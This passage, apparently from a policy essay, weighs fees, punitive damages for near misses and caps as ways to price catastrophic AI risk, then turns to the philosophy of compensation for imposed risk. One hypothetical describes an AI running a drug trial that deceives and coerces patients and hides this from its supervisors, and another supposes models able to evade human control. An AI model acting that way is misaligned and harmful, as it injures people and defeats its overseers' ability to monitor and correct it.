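A government could easily check the identities of five AI developers, though it would have to count each company and its subsidiaries as one contributor. It would be harder to stop so few companies from agreeing to fund research that mainly improved their products, which would let them recover much of their fees. An independent panel could limit this by deciding which projects counted as safety research, but its members would need enough expertise to make many of the judgements that the formula was supposed to replace.

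### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (January 2024), Weil proposed using the courts instead. They would award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, when an AI system did limited harm in a way that suggested it could have caused an uninsurable catastrophe. The award would equal the expected harm of the catastrophe that did not happen. Weil also suggested that a legislature send part of the money to an AI safety fund.

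Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it struggles to find volunteers, it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The court finds that deploying the system also created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each patient therefore receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation.

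The general formula appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024):

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

S is one plaintiff's punitive award, and N is the expected harm too large to compensate. C_P is the plaintiff's own compensation, and C_T is the total harm that courts could compensate. E_P measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is connected to the catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halved the injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they would cut that risk by only 10%. E_A is the average of this measure across all the injuries.

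Suppose the AI system deceived 50 of the patients, while the other 50 were harmed by a simple dosing error. If E_P is 1 for deception and 0.2 for the dosing error, the average is 0.6. Each deceived patient would receive $33.3 million and each of the others $6.7 million. The developer would still pay $2 billion in all, but it could avoid more of that sum by preventing the deception, the failure that could have led to catastrophe.

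The award also needs to account for the chance that no near miss happens. If a developer expects only a 10% chance of a lawsuit like this one, a $2 billion award has an expected cost of $200 million, a tenth of the risk the developer created. The award would have to be $20 billion to provide the full incentive. The formula produces that figure if C_T is the compensable harm expected before deployment, which would be $1 million here. Weil defines C_T that way but also suggests measuring it by the harm the system actually did, which would make the incentive too weak.

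A developer might be unable to pay larger awards, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil accepted that an award for a large enough risk would itself be too big to collect. He said insurance policies tended to stop at about $10 billion, although his paper had assumed companies could insure up to $1 trillion. He would start with a low limit and let developers prove they could buy more cover.

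### Objections and replies

Trout argues that surveys would make better use of private information than the alternatives do. Jurors know little about AI, and the defendant has a strong incentive to hide what it knew. Weil replied on AXRP that jurors would hear experts from both sides and would have seen how the system failed. He said their mistakes would not matter much as long as the awards were right on average. That is true only if the defendant can pay even the largest awards. Suppose the correct award is $2 billion, but half of juries award $1 billion and half award $3 billion. A developer with $2 billion would pay only $1.5 billion on average, because it could not pay the $3 billion awards in full.

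The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. The more dangerous features from a checklist an accident displayed, the higher the damages would be. Weil considers the checklist arbitrary and hard to apply, though he would welcome a simpler formula that followed the risk closely.

Trout also claims that developers would see more clearly under his fees which risks to reduce. A developer would know its fee when it planned a training run and could see what would lower it. Under Weil's proposal, it would have to guess what a jury might decide years later. Weil answers that developers understand their own systems better than any official does, so they should work out which precautions to take. He would also require developers to carry more liability insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer would then pay for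 risk before deployment, as under Trout's scheme, but an insurer would set the price.

A third objection is that there may be no near miss. Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that his scheme would not work well if developers expected few warnings before a catastrophe. Developers might also prevent the small failures that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil would counter this by giving heavy weight to E_P, so that developers gained little from preventing accidents unrelated to the catastrophe. This helps only if the court can tell which accidents are related.

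Finally, American law does not allow such awards. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and Weil found no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. The award in the clinical trial case would be 200 times the compensation, but the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. Weil thinks state courts could change the first two rules but expects legislatures to be more willing. A statute would also warn developers in advance, which might satisfy the Court's concern about fair notice.

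Weil has kept the core of the proposal. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (November 2024) added that insurers might cover liability for near misses. Some states, including California and New York, do not let insurers pay punitive damages, so their legislatures would also have to change that rule. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk by Weil in February 2026 on the same combination of strict liability, insurance and punitive damages.

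### From $80 million to $800 billion

Trout's fee and Weil's award both depend on the probability of a catastrophe and its cost. American regulators value a life at about $10 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worthwhile. At that rate, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, more than 600 times the world's annual output.

| Chance that a training run causes extinction | Expected loss |
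|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | $80 million |
| 1 in 10 million | $8 billion |
| 1 in a million | $80 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $800 billion |

A leading developer could treat $80 million as an ordinary cost of training a model, while a charge of $800 billion would stop almost any project. The choice between them depends on a probability that nobody can measure, and experts' estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. In September 2026 an Anthropic employee put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). If a 10% risk were spread equally across 1,000 large training runs, each would have about a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing extinction, and the charge would be about $8 trillion a run.

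The value of a life is also open to dispute, but it matters less. A charge of $800 billion is $100 for each person on Earth, and people in poor countries would probably accept much less than Americans to bear a 1-in-100,000 risk. Using a tenth of the American figure would reduce the charge to $80 billion, but that tenfold reduction is small compared with the 10,000-fold difference between the first and last rows of the table. Counting people who would otherwise have been born in later centuries could raise the charge enormously.

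The fee could depend more on how the government combines the experts' estimates than on the estimates themselves. Suppose nine experts estimate the chance at 1 in a billion and the tenth at 1 in 10,000. The median is 1 in a billion, so the fee is $80 million. The average is about 1 in 100,000, so the fee is $800 billion. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the average gives the correct expected harm. But one expert then determines almost the entire fee, and a developer on the panel could shut down a rival by exaggerating the risk. The median is harder to manipulate but gives no weight to the tenth expert, who might be the only one to have noticed the danger.

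Punitive damages could cover only part of this range. If a company worth $500 billion expected a 10% chance of a near miss, punitive damages could cover an expected catastrophic loss of at most $50 billion, which corresponds to a 1-in-1.6-million chance of extinction. An advance fee has no such limit, because a developer that could not pay it would not be allowed to start.

### Fees, caps and bans

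Weil said on AXRP that if officials could tell in advance how dangerous a model was, they could simply decide whether to allow it. He prefers liability to a tax because AI has no unit of risk like a tonne of carbon dioxide, which does the same damage whoever emits it. Two models trained with the same computing power may differ greatly in how safe they are, which is a strong objection to a tax on model size. Trout's fee would differ between two such models, provided the experts could tell which was safer.

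Martin Weitzman's "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974) is the classic economic comparison of charges and limits. A regulator must choose one of them before knowing how much it will cost firms to reduce a harm. A charge fixes the price of the harm but leaves its amount uncertain, and a limit does the reverse. In simplified notation, Weitzman's result is

advantage of a charge over a limit = σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

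Here σ² measures the uncertainty about the cost of each further reduction, c is how quickly that cost rises, and b is how quickly the benefit of each further reduction falls. A charge is better when c is larger than b. For example, with σ² = 4 and c = 2, the charge's advantage is 0.5 if b is 1 and −2 if b is 6.

If each training run adds the same tiny chance of extinction, every run that developers cancel brings the same benefit, so b is close to zero and a fee is better than a limit on the number of runs. But if models are fairly safe until they can evade human control and very dangerous afterwards, b is large near that point. A limit on capabilities is then safer, because a fee set slightly too low could let a developer build a model that can evade control.

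Disagreement about the probability does not by itself favour a limit over a fee, because officials who mistook a 1-in-100,000 risk for 1 in a billion would set the fee too low and the limit too high. A stronger argument for limits is that a model's value and danger may rise together. If a model turns out to be more capable than anyone expected, its owner will be more willing to pay a fixed fee just when the risk has grown.

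| Rule | What officials must judge | If officials greatly underestimate the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for each run | The probability and cost of a catastrophe | Developers pay too little and proceed |
| Cap on computing power | How large a run is safe | Dangerous runs below the cap proceed |
| Licence | Whether a developer's safety evidence is good enough | Dangerous runs proceed unless inspectors find the fault |
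| Prohibition above a capability level | Which capabilities are too dangerous | Dangerous models below the prohibited level proceed |

A cap on computing power is the easiest of these to check, but it becomes looser as developers learn to do more with less computation. A licence can take account of how a model behaves, though Weil does not trust a government to make a yes-or-no licensing decision well. He would have the regulator set the amount of insurance a model needs and let the developer proceed if it can buy that much. The premium would reflect the risk of extinction only through the punitive damages the insurer might owe for near misses.

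A ban is the most wasteful option if the danger turns out to be small, because it stops valuable projects along with worthless ones. Weil also thinks a worldwide ban would be extraordinarily hard to enforce. A national fee of $800 billion would also be hard to enforce, since developers could move their training runs to a country that charged nothing.

Trout now describes pricing the risk as the critical challenge for a federal backstop, and warns that a badly designed backstop would merely subsidise AI companies. He wants researchers to compare alternatives, including a scheme that requires security measures without trying to price the risk. A government could also combine a fee with a limit, for example by charging for runs that its experts considered less than 1 in 10 million likely to cause extinction and refusing to allow the rest. The highest fee would then be just under $8 billion,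 which a large developer could pay. Misjudging a run near the limit would matter more than under a fee alone, because a slightly higher estimate would turn a charge of nearly $8 billion into a refusal.

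## Whether paying for a risk makes it permissible

Even if a government measures a risk correctly and makes a firm pay for all of it, the people in danger could still object that nobody asked for their consent. If a man takes a car without permission and leaves its full value in cash, the owner has lost no money, but most people would still call it theft.

Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, uses a test case adapted from Elizabeth Ashford and Rahul Kumar. Ten million people live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million chance over a lifetime of being severely injured by falling aircraft parts, so about ten of them will be. One of them, an Amish farmer named Jeb, loses his left arm. If $500,000 would make up for such an injury, the expected harm is 50 cents per person, or $5 million in all, which is far less than passengers gain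 from flying.

### Nozick on risks without consent

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick compared a person's rights to a boundary that others may cross only with permission. He asked why the law should not let people cross it without permission if they pay full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off than if nothing had happened.

One objection to letting people cause harm as long as they compensate the victims is that it sets an unfair price. Suppose a factory would pay up to $1,000 for the right to dump waste on a farmer's field, and the farmer would accept $200. If the factory may dump first and compensate later, it pays $200 and keeps the whole $800 gain. Bargaining would probably have given the farmer some of it. A charge equal to expected harm has the same flaw, since it covers people's losses but gives them no share of the profit.

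Fear is another reason why paying for a risk may not make it permissible. A man who hears that someone slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 might think that person lucky. But if a stranger warned him that someone might break his arm next month, for the same payment, he would spend the month afraid. Other people would be afraid too, and nobody would compensate those who escaped attack. Nozick concluded that the law may prohibit acts that people fear even when they are sure of compensation. He added that no payment can make up for some injuries, and that the person who causes one may not have the money.

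But a ban on everything that lacks consent would go too far. It would punish people for accidents, and sometimes nobody can identify the victim beforehand. An airline cannot ask only Jeb for permission, because it does not know that he is the one it will injure, and asking all ten million people might cost more than the flights are worth. Nozick was therefore willing to allow some acts without consent if they caused no fear and the person responsible paid compensation, but he denied that a marginal gain in efficiency was enough to justify them.

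Nozick listed three possible rules for a risky act. The law could prohibit the act and punish it even if no harm followed. It could allow the act if the risk-taker compensated those actually harmed, which in Jeb's case means $500,000 for each of about ten people. Or it could allow the act if the risk-taker paid everyone exposed, which means 50 cents for each of ten million. Nozick considered this last rule fairer than letting everyone impose ordinary risks without paying, but enormously expensive to run. He also noticed that people could convert one kind of payment into the other by pooling their 50 cents to compensate the victims, or by selling a company their right to $500,000 before anyone was hurt.

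He could not say how small a risk must be to violate nobody's rights. One possible threshold is the expected harm of the most trivial act that violates someone's rights. But in the natural-rights tradition, in which he was working, stealing a penny violates someone's rights, so Jeb's 50 cents is 50 times too much. Small risks from many sources can also add up to a frightening one. Banning them all would be excessive, and taxing each one or choosing which to allow requires a central authority.

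Nozick also considered people who could not pay for the harm they might do. Banning their risky activities restricts people who might never hurt anyone, such as a driver with epilepsy. He proposed that those made safer by a ban should compensate anyone it puts at a special disadvantage, for example by covering the driver's taxi fares. A manufacturer that has to give up a dangerous process but has other profitable options would receive nothing. On this view, a government could stop a firm from operating if it could not pay for the harm it might cause, and would not owe the firm its lost profits.

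This discussion was one step in Nozick's argument that a minimal state is compatible with natural rights. Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that the attempt fails at every step. Nozick admitted that he had no precise principle for deciding which risks payment makes acceptable.

### Justifying a risk to each person

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person's objection counts separately. If killing Bob would spare ten million people a slight discomfort, their discomforts do not add up to outweigh his death, because none of them has a complaint as strong as his.

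Barbara Fried, whom Endörfer quotes, points out that no real conduct is certain beforehand to harm others, so contractualism needs a way to handle risk. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, she asks whether the theory can limit the adding-up of costs and benefits, as it was meant to. Contractualists have proposed two ways to judge risks.

*Ex ante* contractualists compare people's prospects beforehand. Jeb can complain only of a one-in-a-million risk, which is a smaller burden than giving up air travel, so the flights may go ahead. *Ex post* contractualists consider the outcome they expect. Somebody will almost certainly suffer a severe injury, and that person has a stronger complaint than any passenger would have about not flying. The flights must therefore stop unless victims receive enough money that their complaints are no longer stronger. *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, by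 Korbinian Rüger, defends the ex post approach, arguing that ex ante contractualism has implications contractualists would find very hard to accept.

Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualism has a callous implication for compensation. Before the outcome is known, a risk-neutral person has no reason to prefer a one-in-a-million chance of $500,000 to a certain 50 cents. Ex ante contractualists therefore cannot explain why an airline that gave Jeb 50 cents in advance should give him anything more after he loses his arm.

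One reply is that most people dislike risk and would rather have the insurance. Endörfer answers that they would accept a larger payment, such as $10,000. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion instead of $5 million, and passengers could reasonably object. But a much smaller payment might be enough. If $1 were enough, the scheme would cost $10 million, and each of the 100 million passengers would pay ten cents instead of five. Nobody could complain much about the extra five cents, so Endörfer's objection still stands. It would be weaker if Jeb could have bought $500,000 of cover with his dollar and had chosen not to. But few insurers would sell a policy that small, so an airline that wants to treat him decently should provide the cover itself.

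Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, derives a stricter rule from ex ante consent. Regulators should permit a socially beneficial risk only if they can expect it to leave nobody worse off. They could achieve this by setting strict safety standards or by directing some of the benefits to the people exposed. Jeb gets nothing from air travel, so under this rule even the tiny risk it poses to him needs to be offset.

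A consequentialist judges the flights by their total results. If the airlines pay $5 million for the expected harm and still want to fly, the benefits presumably exceed the costs, so charging for the full expected harm leaves only worthwhile risks. This holds only if an airline's profit reflects a real gain to society and not just customers taken from a competitor.

Consequentialists also have no basic objection if Jeb never receives any of the money, because on their view the main purpose of the charge is to stop flights that are not worth their risk.

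### When the victim dies

Suppose falling parts would kill Jeb. The regulators value a life at $10 million, so the charge for ten expected deaths is $100 million, or $10 for each person exposed.

| View | If $500,000 makes up for the injury | If the victim dies |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Payment can be enough if the flights cause little fear, bring large benefits and make prior consent impractical | Paying everyone exposed may be the next best option, but he gives no firm rule |
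| Ex ante contractualism | The flights may go ahead, and 50 cents each improves people's prospects enough to offset the risk | The flights may go ahead, and $10 each does the same |
| Ex post contractualism | The flights may go ahead if victims receive close to full compensation | The flights must stop, unless stopping them would cause a greater number of comparable harms |
| Consequentialism | The flights are acceptable if they are worth more than $5 million | The flights are acceptable if they are worth more than $100 million |

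Nozick suggested a way for people to benefit from compensation for their own deaths. If the law promised $10 million to a victim's estate, Jeb could sell that right while he was alive. The right would be worth at most $10. This is a reasonable payment for a small risk, but the ten people who die get nothing extra.

Nozick also discussed Charles Fried's proposal that people might agree to let one another impose ordinary risks of death, since everyone gains the freedom to drive or run a business. That bargain would not cover Jeb if he imposes no similar risk on anyone else. Nozick himself objected that a child who dies has had no benefit comparable to what the adults gained.

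The size of a charge does not show how the risk is distributed. The charge for ten expected deaths is $100 million whether ten named people face certain death or ten million people each face a one-in-a-million risk. An ex ante contractualist would reject the first arrangement, because none of the ten would have reason to accept certain death so that others could fly. A consequentialist would have to look beyond the expected deaths to find a difference, perhaps to the terror the ten would feel.

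Ex post contractualism has the opposite problem with rare catastrophes. Endörfer would prohibit uncompensable harm only if it was close to certain that someone would suffer it. He thinks this is the case when each of *n* people has a chance of about 1 in *n*, but if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one victim is then only about 63%. Under the flight paths, the chance of at least one death is over 99.99%, so his test would forbid the flights. But it might allow a plant with a 1-in-100,000 chance of an explosion that kills all ten million people, because there is a 99.999% chance that nobody dies. The expected number of deaths from the plant is 100, ten times as many as from the flights.

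Hayenhjelm (2018), in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, looks for a principle strict enough to prevent large-scale catastrophes without halting desirable progress. A constraint based on whether anyone could repair the harm would be stricter on the plant than Endörfer's test is. It would still need a minimum probability below which it didn't apply, since almost any activity might kill someone.

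### Whether a charge becomes a licence

The philosopher Peter Railton objected that in Nozick's theory compensation becomes "nothing but a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends". Hayenhjelm, in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, gives the example of a bully who keeps violating someone's rights and pays full compensation each time. By paying, the bully covers the losses but expresses no regret. She also denies that we can infer consent from the fact that someone is no worse off. For example, a voter who has read only one candidate's policies may prefer that candidate for now, but this preference doesn't entitle anyone else to cast her vote.

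Endörfer agrees that payment cannot excuse some acts, such as firing at a person's legs with a revolver that has bullets in five of its six chambers. Flying over Jeb's farm is different, because the airline is not threatening Jeb and would gladly avoid hitting him.

A price is what someone pays to do something the law allows, while a penalty marks the act as forbidden. In Nozick's terms, the law forbids an act if it imposes a penalty on top of compensation. An accurate charge on risk is therefore a price, whatever its legal name, because it covers only the expected harm. Suppose a firm expects to earn $700 million from an activity with an expected harm of $500 million. If the law charges a price of $500 million, the firm will go ahead every year and the regulator will have no complaint. If the law forbids the activity, the total it demands must exceed $700 million even when the firm is certain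 to be caught, and a second offence should cost more than the first.

An experiment suggests that prices can weaken people's sense of obligation. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. Teachers had to stay behind when parents were late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents at least ten minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

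| Average late collections per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

When day-care centres fined parents for collecting their children late, lateness doubled, and it stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two main explanations and could not decide between them. Parents may have seen the teacher's patience as a favour they should not abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Or they may have feared that a centre would expel their child if they were late too often, then learned from the fine that nothing so serious would happen. If the second explanation is right, a charge need not weaken anyone's conscience, and the centres could have avoided the problem by warning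 parents that they would lose their child's place if they were repeatedly late.

The same researchers ran *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) with changes that the economist Ariel Rubinstein had suggested, including letting him phone the managers. This time they recorded how late each family was. Lateness rose again under the fine, most among families who had often been late before, and rose further when the fine ended.

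Other evidence suggests that fines can reduce lateness. Deschamps and Pénin, in *La construction d'une sanction*, found that late-collection penalties at leisure centres in Asnières-sur-Seine, a French commune, significantly reduced lateness after a year. In online surveys about an imaginary day-care centre, people also said a fine would make them more punctual, though parents do not always act as they say they would. The Haifa result shows that a small charge can backfire, but Gneezy and Rustichini expected a large enough one to work.

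The Haifa fine was also a poor example of an accurate charge. Parents paid the same for being ten minutes late as for an hour, and the owner kept the money rather than passing it to the teacher who stayed late. If the teacher would happily stay for 20 shekels and a parent would pay 50, a charge of 30 paid to the teacher would increase lateness and leave both better off.

Companies may respond differently from parents because they already compare costs routinely. Shoukry found that American banks that could save more by improving their risk category were more likely to improve it. But a company's engineers and managers may also have moral scruples about risk, and their colleagues could argue against those scruples by pointing out that the company has paid the charge. A regulator can reduce this danger by enforcing minimum precautions separately, so that no firm can pay to avoid them.

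### Who should receive the money

Nozick thought the people who benefit from pollution should compensate those it harms. An airport could pay to soundproof nearby houses and then compensate the owners for any remaining loss of value. The same principle applied to risk favours paying the people exposed, which is also the surest way to meet Morgan-Knapp's condition that nobody should expect to be worse off. The obstacle is the expense of making the payments when, say, ten million people are owed 50 cents each. For pollution that cost every American 20 cents, Nozick suggested that lawyers could sue on behalf of the public and keep whatever nobody claimed, which might be most of the money.

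A compensation fund suits injuries like Jeb's, where a large payment can help a few people a great deal. If victims die, the fund can support their families but cannot compensate the victims themselves. For risks of death, it is better to spend the money on safety, as Trout would do with his fees, because this protects people who would otherwise have died. The spending must reduce the danger to the people exposed, so a new engine that saves fuel but sheds just as many parts would not help Jeb.

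Paying the charge to the public treasury is easiest to justify on consequentialist grounds, since the charge discourages bad risks whoever receives the money. Nozick noted that governments might use monetary penalties to pay for their other activities, as long as the offenders had fully compensated their victims. But Jeb gains very little if the government spends $5 million on a motorway at the other end of the country. A government that relies on the revenue also has a reason to keep the risky activity going.

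### People who neither consent nor collect

If four million of the people under the flight paths live across a border, $2 million of the $5 million charge is for risks to them. If the national treasury keeps that money, it is charging for risks to foreigners and spending the proceeds on its own citizens. The government could pass the $2 million to the neighbouring state, or let foreign victims claim from its fund, as the oil spill funds do. Neither arrangement amounts to consent, because people abroad cannot vote out the officials who approve the flights.

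Parents can accept money on their children's behalf, but a child who dies at six will have had little use of it. Every adult faced the same risks in childhood, but Nozick doubted that pointing this out helped much. Those adults survived to enjoy the benefits of imposing risks on others, which a child who dies never does.

Future people cannot receive a payment today, but a government can save for them. At a return of 2% a year above inflation, $1 million would grow to about $7.2 million in a century, which could help to repair a leaking waste store. The money would be useless after a disaster that left no survivors. For that kind of risk, the charge can benefit future people only if it is spent on precautions. Precautions would also protect children and foreigners, so the wider and more lasting a danger is, the stronger the case for spending the charge on reducing it.

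### The same risk without a charge

A defender of charges can admit that Jeb never consented and reply that he is better off facing the risk with a payment than without one. This is correct if the government would have allowed the flights anyway. Abolishing the charge because he didn't consent would then leave him in the same danger with less money, and airlines would have less reason to check their planes.

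The reply assumes that the charge does not increase the risk. Suppose airlines that have paid feel entitled to fly over Jeb's farm twice as often. His lifetime risk rises to two in a million, and he receives $1 instead of nothing. If $500,000 would make up for his injury, he is still no worse off. If the accident would kill him, or officials have undervalued his arm, he might reasonably prefer the smaller risk without the payment.

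The reply also overlooks that the government could ban the flights. An official who had been going to ban them cannot defend allowing them by saying that an uncharged risk would have been worse, because under the ban Jeb would have faced no risk at all. A guarantee of full compensation may be a good enough reason to allow the flights when money can repair the injuries, but for deaths she needs a justification that does not depend on the payment. Endörfer accepts such a justification for ambulances, which may speed through traffic if they save more lives than they take.
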